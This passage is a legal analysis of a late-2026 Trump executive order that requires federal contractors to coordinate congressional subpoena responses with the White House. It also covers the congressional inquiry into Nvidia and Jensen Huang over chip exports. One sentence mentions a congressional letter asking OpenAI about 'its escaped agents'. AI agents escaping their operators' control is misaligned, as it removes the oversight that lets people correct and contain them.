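If a company disobeys, agencies must consider canceling its contracts, suspending it, or debarring it (excluding it from future federal contracts), but they don't have to impose any of these penalties. An agency that depends on the company's product may prefer to do nothing.

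The order requires contractors to report and coordinate, but they must withhold only communications that officials have called privileged. Some critics have described it as broader than that. Law professor Steve Vladeck wrote that it purports to make contractors clear any interaction with Congress through the White House (Vladeck (2026), in *264. Congressional Oversight Isn’t a Crime*). An agency might still treat a quick delivery of ordinary documents as a breach, because the order's stated policy is "preventing and prohibiting uncoordinated disclosures". The order also says Congress cannot receive privileged material until the executive branch has had a chance to assert the privilege. Officials could take weeks to review a large set of emails, and House subpoenas lapse in January 2029.

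The White House's Office of Management and Budget must write guidance for agencies, and agencies must promptly tell contractors about their obligations. One question for the guidance is how the order applies to existing contracts. Presidents usually impose such duties through clauses in new or amended contracts, and a company with an existing contract could argue that it never agreed to the new duty.

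### The procurement law behind it

Trump cited his constitutional powers and the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets presidents set policies they consider necessary for economical and efficient federal purchasing. The order on executive privilege therefore emphasizes waste, arguing that contractors and agencies duplicate work at taxpayers' expense when they pursue separate legal strategies over the same congressional request.

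Presidents have used the Act for aims beyond purchasing. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington let Jimmy Carter deny large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price standards, because lower inflation could reduce the government's costs. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court struck down Bill Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labor law allowed such replacements. Several appeals courts later ruled against Biden's COVID-19 vaccine requirement for contractors' employees.

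Lawyers disagree about how much power the Act gives a president. The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* calls the Act a broad grant of discretion and argues that choosing whom to do business with is not regulation. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape* is more skeptical and notes that presidents have used contractor orders for policies they probably could not have gotten through Congress. That is true here too, because a Democratic Congress would not pass a law that helped companies resist its own subpoenas.

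*Reich* is probably a challenger's best precedent. Congress has made it a crime to refuse a valid subpoena, and a president cannot use purchasing rules to require what another statute forbids. The administration would reply that a subpoena cannot validly demand privileged material, and a court would then have to decide how far the privilege extends.

Congress could also overrule the order by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* describes how the 112th Congress (2011–2013) used a defense bill to prevent any order requiring contractors to disclose their political contributions. Democrats could attach a similar ban to a defense bill in 2027, but they would need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

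### Whether executive privilege can cover a company's messages

Executive privilege is the president's claim to keep certain executive branch communications from Congress and the courts. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognized the privilege but made Nixon hand over his tapes because they were needed as evidence in a criminal trial. The privilege is strongest for communications with the president or his close White House advisers about his decisions. Agencies have a weaker privilege for their own deliberations. The appeals court in Washington said in *In re Sealed Case* (1997) that this weaker privilege disappears when there is reason to suspect government misconduct.

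Before the midterms, the administration had argued that executive privilege can extend to people outside government. On August 10, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the White House counsel that the privilege can cover a president's communications with private advisers if those communications relate to official presidential decisions, involve or reflect communications with the president or his direct advisers, and are confidential (Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026)). Courts do not have to follow the opinion. In early September, *What OLC’s Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (Wright and Ganapathy, 2026) analyzed its consequences for investigations of companies.

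The office's argument is reasonable, because presidents need expertise that their staff may lack, and an outside scientist might speak less frankly if Congress could read the advice. But the order goes further than the opinion. It says Congress cannot obtain privileged information "shared between Federal employees and Federal contractors", and most federal employees are not direct advisers to the president. An email from a Pentagon purchasing officer to a software company would normally fail the office's second condition and at most might qualify for the agencies' weaker privilege.

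In *Nixon*, the Supreme Court recognized a general privilege for presidential communications and gave extra weight to military and diplomatic secrets. No Supreme Court decision excludes everyone outside government from that privilege. Nick Akerman, a former Watergate prosecutor, therefore overstates the case when he argues that the privilege does not exist between the executive branch and contractors, and that *Nixon* limited it mainly to national security (Akerman (2026), in *TRUMP IS SHAKING DOWN GOVERNMENT CONTRACTORS TO OBSTRUCT CONGRESS*).

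A better objection is that many contractors want something from the government. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat Native American tribes as the government's consultants when they were arguing for their own share of scarce water. That case concerned public records law, so it does not settle what Congress can obtain. But a company that lobbies the White House for export permission looks more like those tribes than like a neutral expert.

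Congress can overcome even a valid claim of privilege. In a 1974 case over Nixon's tapes, the appeals court in Washington said a Senate committee had to show that the evidence was "demonstrably critical" to its work. The committee failed, partly because another committee already had copies of the tapes. Investigators would therefore have to explain why a particular message matters to a particular bill, which is harder than showing an ordinary legislative purpose.

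### The administration's case and two replies

The White House argues, in a fact sheet quoted by ABC News, that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if Congress can obtain it, which would "deadlock critical government programs". The concern is fair for weapons designs or intelligence methods, but the classification system already protects those, and some members and staff of Congress have clearance to see them. The argument is much weaker for an email explaining why a company won a contract.

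Ahdout, a law professor at the University of Virginia, warned in *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order* (2026) that the order may force contractors to risk contempt of Congress by denying requests for information. In *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, described a choice between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow."

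"Existential" fits some companies better than others. Debarment would be a disaster for Palantir, which depends heavily on federal work, but less harmful to Alphabet and Amazon, which earn most of their money elsewhere. Tillipman's point about timing applies to all of them. An agency can suspend a contractor immediately, whereas a contempt vote takes months and the current Justice Department would probably not prosecute, so a company thinking only about 2027 would obey the White House.

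### A subpoena to an AI company with defense contracts

Suppose an AI company sells its model to the Pentagon. In February 2027, House Oversight subpoenas two years of the company's messages with the White House. Some are about limits on chip exports that Trump was about to decide, some are about a donation for his ballroom, and the rest are about the Pentagon contract.

The company must immediately report the subpoena to the White House and the Pentagon. Officials then tell it which messages to withhold. Their claim is strongest for the export messages, especially if an aide asked for the company's views on the president's behalf. The ballroom messages seem to fail the first condition in the Justice Department's opinion, since raising private money for a building is hard to describe as an official presidential decision, though the White House might try. But the order leaves that judgment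 to the officials, so they could tell the company to withhold all three groups of messages.

| Choice | Risk from the administration | Risk from Congress | Who could go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | Lost contracts, suspension or debarment | None for refusing | The Justice Department, to stop delivery; the company, to fight a penalty |
| Withhold what officials call privileged and deliver the rest | Low | Contempt over the withheld messages | The House, to enforce; a prosecutor |
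| Withhold everything | Low | Contempt, with a weaker defense | The House, to enforce; a prosecutor |
| Seek a ruling before responding | Lost goodwill, possibly lost business | Contempt if the committee won't wait | The company, against the agencies |

If the company delivers everything, the Pentagon can cancel its contract for convenience. The government then pays for completed work and the reasonable costs of ending the contract, but not the profit the company expected from the remaining work. The company could challenge the cancellation before a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims.

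Debarment usually lasts up to three years and applies across the executive branch. Procurement rules allow agencies to use it only to protect the government, not to punish. An agency would therefore have to explain why obeying a congressional subpoena makes a supplier irresponsible. The company could ask a federal district court to review that explanation. But a suspension takes effect before the company can respond, and customers may leave while the company waits for a ruling.

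It could also argue that the government retaliated against it for protected speech. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment limits the government's power to drop a contractor for speaking out, and in 2014 it protected a public employee's testimony under subpoena. A recent case may also help. Vladeck notes that in November 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that the administration probably violated the First Amendment by canceling grants to suppress researchers' viewpoints. The government would answer that it is protecting confidential information regardless of anyone's viewpoint.

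If the company withholds the messages, it risks a fine for contempt, and the named executive risks prison. They could argue that their refusal was not willful because the government had told them to withhold the messages. An official instruction should be a better excuse than a private lawyer's advice, but it might not protect an executive who followed an obviously baseless claim. A prosecutor appointed by Trump's successor could test that defense. The company should therefore ask the White House for a written instruction that identifies each message and the reason for withholding it.

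The company can't normally sue the committee, but it could sue the agencies and ask a judge to declare that it may comply. A trade association might bring the same case so that no single contractor had to oppose the White House. The Justice Department could also sue first, as it did in 1976. A House subcommittee had subpoenaed AT&T for FBI letters requesting the company's help with wiretaps, and President Gerald Ford told AT&T to refuse. AT&T decided it had to comply anyway, so the department sued to stop it. The subcommittee's chair joined the case to defend the subpoena.

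In *United States v. AT&T*, the appeals court in Washington sent the two sides back to negotiate instead of declaring an outright winner. In 1977 it set out a procedure that let congressional staff inspect a sample of the government's records. The case shows that a judge can hear such a dispute without putting a member of Congress on trial, and that a contractor can defy a president's instruction. But AT&T was in a stronger position than an AI company with three or four rivals, because it was then the national telephone monopoly and Ford could hardly have taken the government's business elsewhere.

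The threat of debarment would be weaker for companies the Pentagon needs. The Pentagon would find it awkward to debar SpaceXAI, for example, after a Pentagon official vouched for Grok's national security value in the turbine lawsuit.

### Which companies and records the order reaches

The order covers Palantir, SpaceX and the large cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell to federal agencies. It also covers any of the four AI developers awarded Pentagon contracts in 2025 that still have federal business. SpaceXAI would have to tell the White House about a demand for Trump's conversations with Grok, and officials could then tell the company to withhold them. A committee would reply that a chatbot is a product rather than an adviser.

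Whether other companies are covered depends on their contracts. The government often buys Apple and Nvidia products through other sellers, so either company could be a subcontractor on some sales even if it holds no direct contract. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, but a small federal agreement might be enough to make it a contractor. QTS, the data center builder, could be a subcontractor if a tenant uses its buildings for federal work, but a developer with no federal business is not covered.

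Under the order, a contractor must report a request only if it concerns the company's communications or work with the executive branch, and many of the records Democrats want have nothing to do with either.

| Records | Must a contractor report the request? | How strong is a privilege claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with Trump or his senior aides about a pending decision | Yes | Strongest, though a committee can show need |
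| Messages with the Pentagon or ICE about a contract | Yes | Weak |
| Internal emails about a political or ballroom gift | Only if the request also concerns contact with officials | Weak, except where an email repeats a presidential conversation |
| Safety tests and incident logs | Only if they are part of federal work | Very weak for ordinary commercial testing |
| NDAs with counties and contracts with utilities | No | None |

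Raskin's inquiry into local NDAs therefore looks safe from the order. Pallone's is only partly safe, because he asked SpaceXAI for its messages with federal bodies as well as local ones. Here too, a committee could issue separate subpoenas for the federal and local messages.

Committees can also seek documents and testimony from people the order does not bind. A lobbyist with no federal contract may have the same emails as the client, and a former executive can testify about a meeting. Trump could still claim privilege over what they know, but they have no federal contracts for him to threaten. Federal whistleblower law, which an executive order can't repeal, also protects contractors' employees who tell members of Congress about gross waste or lawbreaking connected with a federal contract.

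### The Justice Department's letters to Democrats

Scharf told Garcia on November 9 that the investigations Democrats were planning "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Two days later, Aaron Reitz, the US attorney for the Southern District of Texas, began sending letters to Democratic Senators Richard Blumenthal, Elissa Slotkin, Elizabeth Warren and Adam Schiff, and to Democratic Representatives Garcia and Raskin. Raw Story's *White House thrashes 'sham investigations' into Trump as experts see empty threats* (2026) identifies Reitz as a former Republican candidate for Texas attorney general.

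Blumenthal's letter concerned his inquiry into donations for the White House ballroom. Reitz told him to preserve every document and communication about his investigations or face "significant legal consequences", including court sanctions and an instruction that jurors could assume missing evidence was unfavorable to him. Those remedies normally apply in a lawsuit, but Reitz had announced only what he called a "preliminary inquiry".

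He cited two civil rights crimes. Section 242 of the federal criminal code punishes officials who willfully deprive someone of a constitutional right, normally with up to a year in prison. Section 241 punishes conspiracies against people's rights with up to ten years. The supposed victims were Trump's associates and, in Blumenthal's case, the ballroom donors, who include Apple, Nvidia and Google.

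Reitz bases his argument on the rule that congressional investigations need a legislative purpose. He wrote to Raskin on November 19 that whatever Democrats had planned "must have a legitimate legislative purpose". Under his theory, a lawmaker who investigates Trump's allies out of revenge has no such purpose, so the investigation violates the allies' rights and may be a crime.

The first step is correct as a general statement of law, but the rest doesn't follow. Vladeck objects that the letters take limits that courts have always enforced in civil disputes over subpoenas and treat them as criminal. The letters also concern investigations that had barely begun.

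In Justice Connection's *Oversight Is Not a Crime* (2026), Mark Blumberg, who spent nearly 30 years as a prosecutor in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, explained that the statutes require proof of a specific intent to violate a right that the law has already made definite. Nobody has a right not to be investigated by Congress. Blumberg acknowledged that forcing groups to name their members and donors can burden the freedom of association, but he said the protection exists for people who might suffer reprisals for joining unpopular causes. He did not think it suited corporations with federal contracts that donate seven- and eight-figure sums for a government building.

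### The Speech or Debate Clause

Even if a lawmaker's conduct fit the statutes, the Constitution would almost certainly block the case. Members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in either chamber. The Supreme Court has extended that protection to other legislative acts, including issuing a subpoena (*Eastland*), and to aides doing work that would be protected if a member did it (*Gravel v. United States*, 1972).

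The protection has limits. *United States v. Brewster* (1972) let prosecutors charge a former senator with taking bribes, because accepting money is not a legislative act. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court held that a senator's press releases and newsletters fell outside the Clause. Garcia's "LAWYER UP" post probably falls outside it too. But the First Amendment would protect a political slogan like that, and prosecutors still couldn't build a case on the subpoenas he issued afterward. If a lawmaker offered to drop a subpoena for a donation, the Clause would not prevent a bribery charge. As Vladeck and Blumberg describe Reitz's letters, they contain no such allegation.

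A prosecutor could still cause trouble without winning a conviction. The appeals court in Washington has held that the Clause also protects members from having to reveal legislative papers to investigators, though some other appeals courts read it more narrowly. Reitz works in Texas, where the Washington ruling is not binding, but he would need to connect the alleged crime to his district, since the committees work in the capital.

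Bob Bauer, White House counsel under Obama, and Jack Goldsmith, who led the Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, agreed that such an investigation has no legal basis. They also debated, in *The Escalating Confrontation Between the Administration and the Incoming Congress* (2026), how much the Democrats' rhetoric matters in light of *Mazars*. It probably matters most under that decision's stricter test for Trump's own papers, where a post about revenge could do more damage than in any criminal case.

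Vladeck dismissed the letters as political posturing. He pointed out that the one to Warren was full of references to tomahawks and scalps, and that Reitz posted it with the caption "My first arrow shot". Raw Story took the legal argument more seriously, describing the letters as a blueprint for how the White House will try to undermine the investigations. The executive order supports that reading, since it also says that Congress needs a valid legislative purpose to seek information from contractors, and that the purpose must not "intrude on core Executive functions". Congress should be able to meet that condition for most contracts, because it provides the money and writes the purchasing laws.

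### The Democrats' answers

Garcia has responded more forcefully to the order than to doubts about his purpose. Rubin (2026), in *Trump's Panicked Effort to Stop Congressional Investigations*, quotes him asking, "What is the White House trying to hide?" Garcia said that Trump wanted to stop Democrats from exposing waste, fraud and corruption, and that "we're just getting started".

Garcia gave a more useful answer in connection with the preservation letters he sent that week to 12 people, including Vice President JD Vance and Trump's two eldest sons. He said the inquiries would "lay the groundwork for legislation which helps all Americans". Scharf replied that Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel compliance. That was true in November, but in 2027 a chair who names a possible law in each subpoena will have a stronger case than one who talks only about exposing corruption.

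Rubin, a columnist opposed to Trump, wrote that contractors would be foolish to obey a "bogus" order and anger Congress. That advice is too simple for a company that could lose its largest customer within days. A cautious contractor would report the request, give the committee everything officials have not claimed as privileged, and list what it is withholding. The committee would then have a specific claim to challenge, and the company could show a later prosecutor that it had tried to comply.

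Inquisitr reported on November 21 that it was not yet known whether any contractor had already received a request covered by the order. Some letters sent earlier in 2026 seem to qualify. Pallone asked SpaceXAI in July for its messages with the White House, and Casar asked OpenAI in August which authorities it had warned about its escaped agents. If those requests are still pending, both companies may have had to report them as soon as the order took effect.

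## Nvidia and Jensen Huang, an inquiry already under way

Republican-led committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, twice in the first three days of December 2026, a month before Democrats could compel anyone to appear. They asked whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally and whether Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang through a woman he had an affair with. Huang has advised Trump on AI, and Nvidia gave $25 million for the White House ballroom. Huang had resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, a day after Trump publicly called for his return.

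### What chip export controls forbid

Since 2022 the Commerce Department has required a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has generally refused to grant one for the best of them. A company in Malaysia that legally buys a restricted chip still needs a license to ship it to China. The rules have been much less strict about remote access, so a Chinese company may be able to rent time on chips it could not import.

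A seller can break the rules even if it ships nothing to China, because it may not sell a chip knowing that the buyer will divert it. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that the chip will be diverted, which officials can infer from a company's willful avoidance of the facts. Willful violations are crimes, but the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

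### Megaspeed and Alice Huang

The allegations center on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips to rent out computing power. US officials have been investigating whether it helped China obtain restricted chips, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a Reuters explainer. Megaspeed offered Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and HGX H100 systems on its website.

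*Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, acquired $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. The Commerce Department reportedly began investigating after inspectors found some Nvidia equipment still sealed at a Malaysian data center. Mills treats this as a sign that Megaspeed meant to ship the equipment elsewhere, but it could also have been waiting for installation.

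In October 2026, The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. The Times said US authorities had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset and that she allegedly passed information to Beijing. She did not respond to the Times, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's claims.

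### Eleven days without Huang

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party sent Nvidia a letter asking about its chip sales in China and Southeast Asia. The committee wanted to know whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips despite U.S. export controls. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its ranking Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, both signed the letter.

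The board stood by him for three more days. Then the Times reported that he had also had an affair with a Nvidia vice president who reported directly to him. He resigned the next day as chief executive, president and director, as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, reported. The timing suggests that the second affair did more than the export allegations to end his tenure.

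Huang soon offered to come back, but the board turned him down, according to *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump intervention* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Days later, on November 23, Nvidia announced that the directors had voted unanimously to reinstate him. They said "input from senior levels" of the government had convinced them that his return would not endanger national security.

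### Trump's part in the reinstatement

Trump made little effort to hide his role. On November 22 he posted that bringing Huang back would be the best thing for the company and the country. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the next day, shortly before the announcement, Trump told a PBS reporter that Huang was "back where he should be", then said Huang soon would be. Trump later said the board had done "what we wanted them to do".

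CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reported that other officials spent the weekend planning and offered the company assurances, and that economic concerns were behind Trump's push. Huang told senators on December 3 that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board.

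None of this shows that Trump threatened Nvidia or promised it anything. But Nvidia needs the administration's permission to sell many of its chips to China, so its directors had reason to take a request from Trump seriously even without a threat.

The basis for the assurances is harder to establish. Nvidia's board relied on the government, and Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that there was no evidence Huang had broken the law and no security risk. Those are separate findings, because Huang could have unknowingly given a foreign intelligence service useful access without breaking any law.

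The board also acted before its own investigation was over. Trump urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of "compliance with U.S. export controls", but Nvidia described the investigation as a response to reports that foreign intelligence had targeted Huang. Nvidia had formed a separate committee of directors for export controls and was only starting to look for a chief compliance officer.

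### Huang's interview on December 1

The House Intelligence Committee, the Foreign Affairs Committee, and the Select Committee on China had planned to interview Huang. The interview took place on December 1, but the official accounts mention only Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee. The day before, CNN reported that a top Democrat had angrily accused a Republican of excluding a key committee, according to Political Wire's *Jeffries Says GOP Is Trying to ‘Bury’ Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026). That committee was probably Intelligence. Its expected Democratic chair, Jim Himes of Connecticut, had said Congress still had questions for Huang.

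Huang testified under oath and in private for more than 11 hours. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republicans' version published that evening, says he couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue those sales had earned, what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or why the sales had stopped. Huang said repeatedly that his general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance.

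He also said he had been in "sporadic" contact with Alice Huang from late 2023 until a few months earlier. According to the Republican summary, at least once in China she had unmonitored access to his phone and computer, which held confidential company information. This does not prove that she copied anything, but a forensic examination of the devices might show whether she did, if he still has them.

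The two chairmen, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee, released the full transcript on December 4. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in its 253 pages, or about one a page, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). The chief executive of a company with tens of thousands of employees could honestly not know about one customer's orders. But Republicans said Huang had had 27 days to prepare, which makes it harder to believe that he had learned so little about this customer by December.

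In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness to his role in our national security". The phrase resembles the legal standard for knowingly allowing diversion, but they applied it more broadly. They also complained that he would sell chips to a company involved in genocide if the sale were legal.

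### Teter's interview on December 2

Teter's interview gave the committees more to investigate. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), he learned in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss a Singaporean investigation of her. Teter understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who referred him to enforcement staff. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation.

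Lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang. He replied that one "must consider the possibility". His reply expresses a lawyer's suspicion about his own chief executive but is not evidence of a favor. A company also has an ordinary reason to ask whether regulators are investigating a large customer. Huang's messages to the two executives before and after the meeting would be better evidence of his motive.

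Teter said he had ordered Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed in October 2025, and that Nvidia had also blocked Speedmatrix. But Nvidia may not have told the computer manufacturers that build its chips into servers and sell them in Southeast Asia about the blocks. That could explain why Speedmatrix, according to Mills, was acquiring equipment until February 2026. The manufacturers' invoices would show whether those deliveries came after Nvidia's block.

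Teter also described how Chinese companies influenced the terms for buying the H200, an older but still powerful chip. Around early 2026, Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for the sales. Teter showed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with several US agencies at Kessler's request. Republicans announced that Chinese military companies had "helped write" the conditions. Regulators often ask buyers and sellers whether proposed terms are workable, so it matters most which edits the government accepted. Comparing the drafts with the final conditions would show this.

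Moolenaar also alleged that Teter had revealed a secret agreement between Nvidia and the Chinese Communist Party (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). He said that Nvidia, to win approval for its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, had agreed not to move critical technology to the United States. China's competition regulator attached public conditions to that deal in 2020, so a committee would need to find out what any unpublished terms required and whether US officials knew about them.

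That evening Moolenaar complained that Teter could not give "straight answers". *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that when the chairmen released the transcript five days later, they said they appreciated his candor. The transcript is a better guide to his testimony than either statement. It also covers how the administration expected to receive a share of Nvidia's revenue from certain sales to China, which gave the government a financial interest in the exports it was regulating.

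### The Senate hearing of December 3

Huang appeared in public two days after his House interview, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing called *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been on the witness list, but Hendrix and Jackson noted that the committee dropped him.

Huang told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, that he now believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were "being smuggled". He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. In 2025, when he was not under oath, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

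Huang also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. That would not fully clear Nvidia, because a company can also break the rules by avoiding facts that would have changed its belief. Nvidia's files on Megaspeed are therefore more important than Huang's recollection of what he believed.

Huang offered a technical remedy, Fleet Intelligence, which can help verify where chips are, but he acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to the Chinese military. Huang answered that the end users were hard to identify because they were not his customers. A tracking system would not solve that problem, because a rented chip can stay in Malaysia while its user is in China.

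The hardest questions came from both parties. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called Huang's support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say", and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. Ricketts wanted to know what the directors knew about Huang's relationships when they let him go and took him back. Huang said he had not volunteered information about his affairs to the board and that the directors had not asked about them directly until recently.

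The Republican-led committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, if he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. At the time, Democrats were still only promising to compel such testimony.

### Nvidia's and the administration's answers

Nvidia said after the hearing that Huang had made clear that the company complies with export control laws. It has also promised to cooperate with the government's investigations. A White House spokesman said the most advanced chips must go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies", and called this a consistent policy.

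A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The statement is somewhat credible because prosecutors do pursue chip smuggling. CRN, the trade publication that ran Martin's article, also reported the 2026 arrest of a reseller's owner over an alleged $300 million scheme. But the official's statement doesn't rule out civil violations, and the department belongs to an administration that had just helped Huang get his job back.

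Officials within the administration also disagree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026, *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*). His complaint gives investigators a good reason to question Lutnick, whatever either party thinks of Trump.

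### What Democrats plan for January

On the day of the reinstatement, Hakeem Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and of what he called corrupt abuse of power by Lutnick. A week later he accused House Republicans of trying to bury the scandal. The accusation was unfair to the two chairmen who questioned Huang for 11 hours the next day and then published the transcript, though Jeffries may have been thinking of the excluded committee.

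Chuck Schumer said Democrats would use their full power to investigate the administration, Huang and other Nvidia executives. Elizabeth Warren, who is expected to take over the Banking Committee, wanted answers from Nvidia's executives and directors about the company's compliance, and an explanation of what "input" the government gave the board and who gave it. Kim asked for a classified briefing and for sworn testimony from Huang, Lutnick and Bessent. Only Huang has testified so far.

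Robert Garcia focused on Trump, saying that a president who has invested in a company should stay out of its board's decisions, according to Hendrix and Jackson. An investigation would need to establish what Nvidia stock Trump held, when he acquired it and who managed it. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted to know who had bought the stock before the announcement, which sent the price sharply higher. Trump posted on a Sunday, when the main exchanges were closed, so a suspicious purchase would most likely have been made the previous Friday or earlier.

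Warren can request some of the government's records without waiting for subpoena power. The 2018 export control law requires the Commerce Department to give information it collects under the law, including license applications, to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or ranking member asks. That right could be hard to enforce if the department refuses. The law does not cover Nvidia's board minutes or notes of calls with officials, and a subpoena to the company would be the most direct way to get them.

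The White House might claim privilege over those calls, perhaps under its November order on federal contractors. A message about who should run a private company does not obviously concern an official presidential decision. The claim could be stronger for a classified assessment of Huang's contacts.

### What Republicans want

Some Republicans asked similar questions. Senator John Curtis of Utah wrote, "Who in our government weighed in? What did they tell the board?" He also asked how the board had concluded there was no risk. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, discussing Lutnick and the Commerce Department's enforcement, said it appeared that "they knowingly allowed this to happen".

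Mast, Moolenaar and Rick Crawford of Arkansas, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said jointly that neither the reinstatement nor Nvidia's internal investigation resolved the national security questions. Mast and Moolenaar want Congress to pass stronger export controls by the end of the year. That goal gives the inquiry an obvious legislative purpose, which Democrats could also rely on in January if the bill fails or leaves gaps.

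| Question | Who has pressed it | What has emerged | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Nvidia ignore signs of diversion? | Both parties | Huang admits smuggling but denies knowing sales | Customer checks, chip location reports, notices to manufacturers |
| Did Huang do favors for Alice Huang? | Mainly Republicans | Teter would not rule it out | Emails about the 2025 meeting |
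| Why did Commerce delay limits on Megaspeed? | Both parties | Bessent's public complaint | Enforcement files, messages between the two departments |
| What did officials tell the board? | Democrats and Curtis | Trump's two calls and Vance's offer | Board minutes, call notes, any written assessment |
| Did anyone trade on the reinstatement? | Gallego | Nothing public | Brokerage records |

### Why Huang's case is unusual

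Trump could help Huang keep his job but not avoid testifying. Huang answered questions in both chambers within ten days of his return, apparently without a subpoena. Refusing would have been risky because Republicans and Democrats might both have voted to hold him in contempt, and because Nvidia needed to reassure customers. Martin reported that at least one had already put a purchase on hold.

Testimony alone has had limits, however, because Huang could say he did not recall Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia's sales ledger would show them, and the chairmen's list of what he couldn't remember would be a good starting point for a document subpoena.

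Other executives are unlikely to face the same pressure from Republicans. The suspicion of Chinese espionage gave Republicans a reason to question a friend of Trump without appearing to attack Trump, and many of them already wanted tighter limits on chips. Palantir's deportation software and Meta's agreements with county officials offer no such reason. If Alex Karp or Mark Zuckerberg faced similar questions, some Republicans would probably call the questioning political revenge.

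Even the agreement on Nvidia may not last once Democrats turn from Megaspeed to Trump's calls. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster against a lawsuit to obtain the records. Britt, Curtis and Kennedy have all criticized Nvidia or the administration over the affair, and their terms run until at least January 2029. But only Curtis has asked the question that bears most directly on the president, and he has not said he would vote to enforce a subpoena to get it answered.
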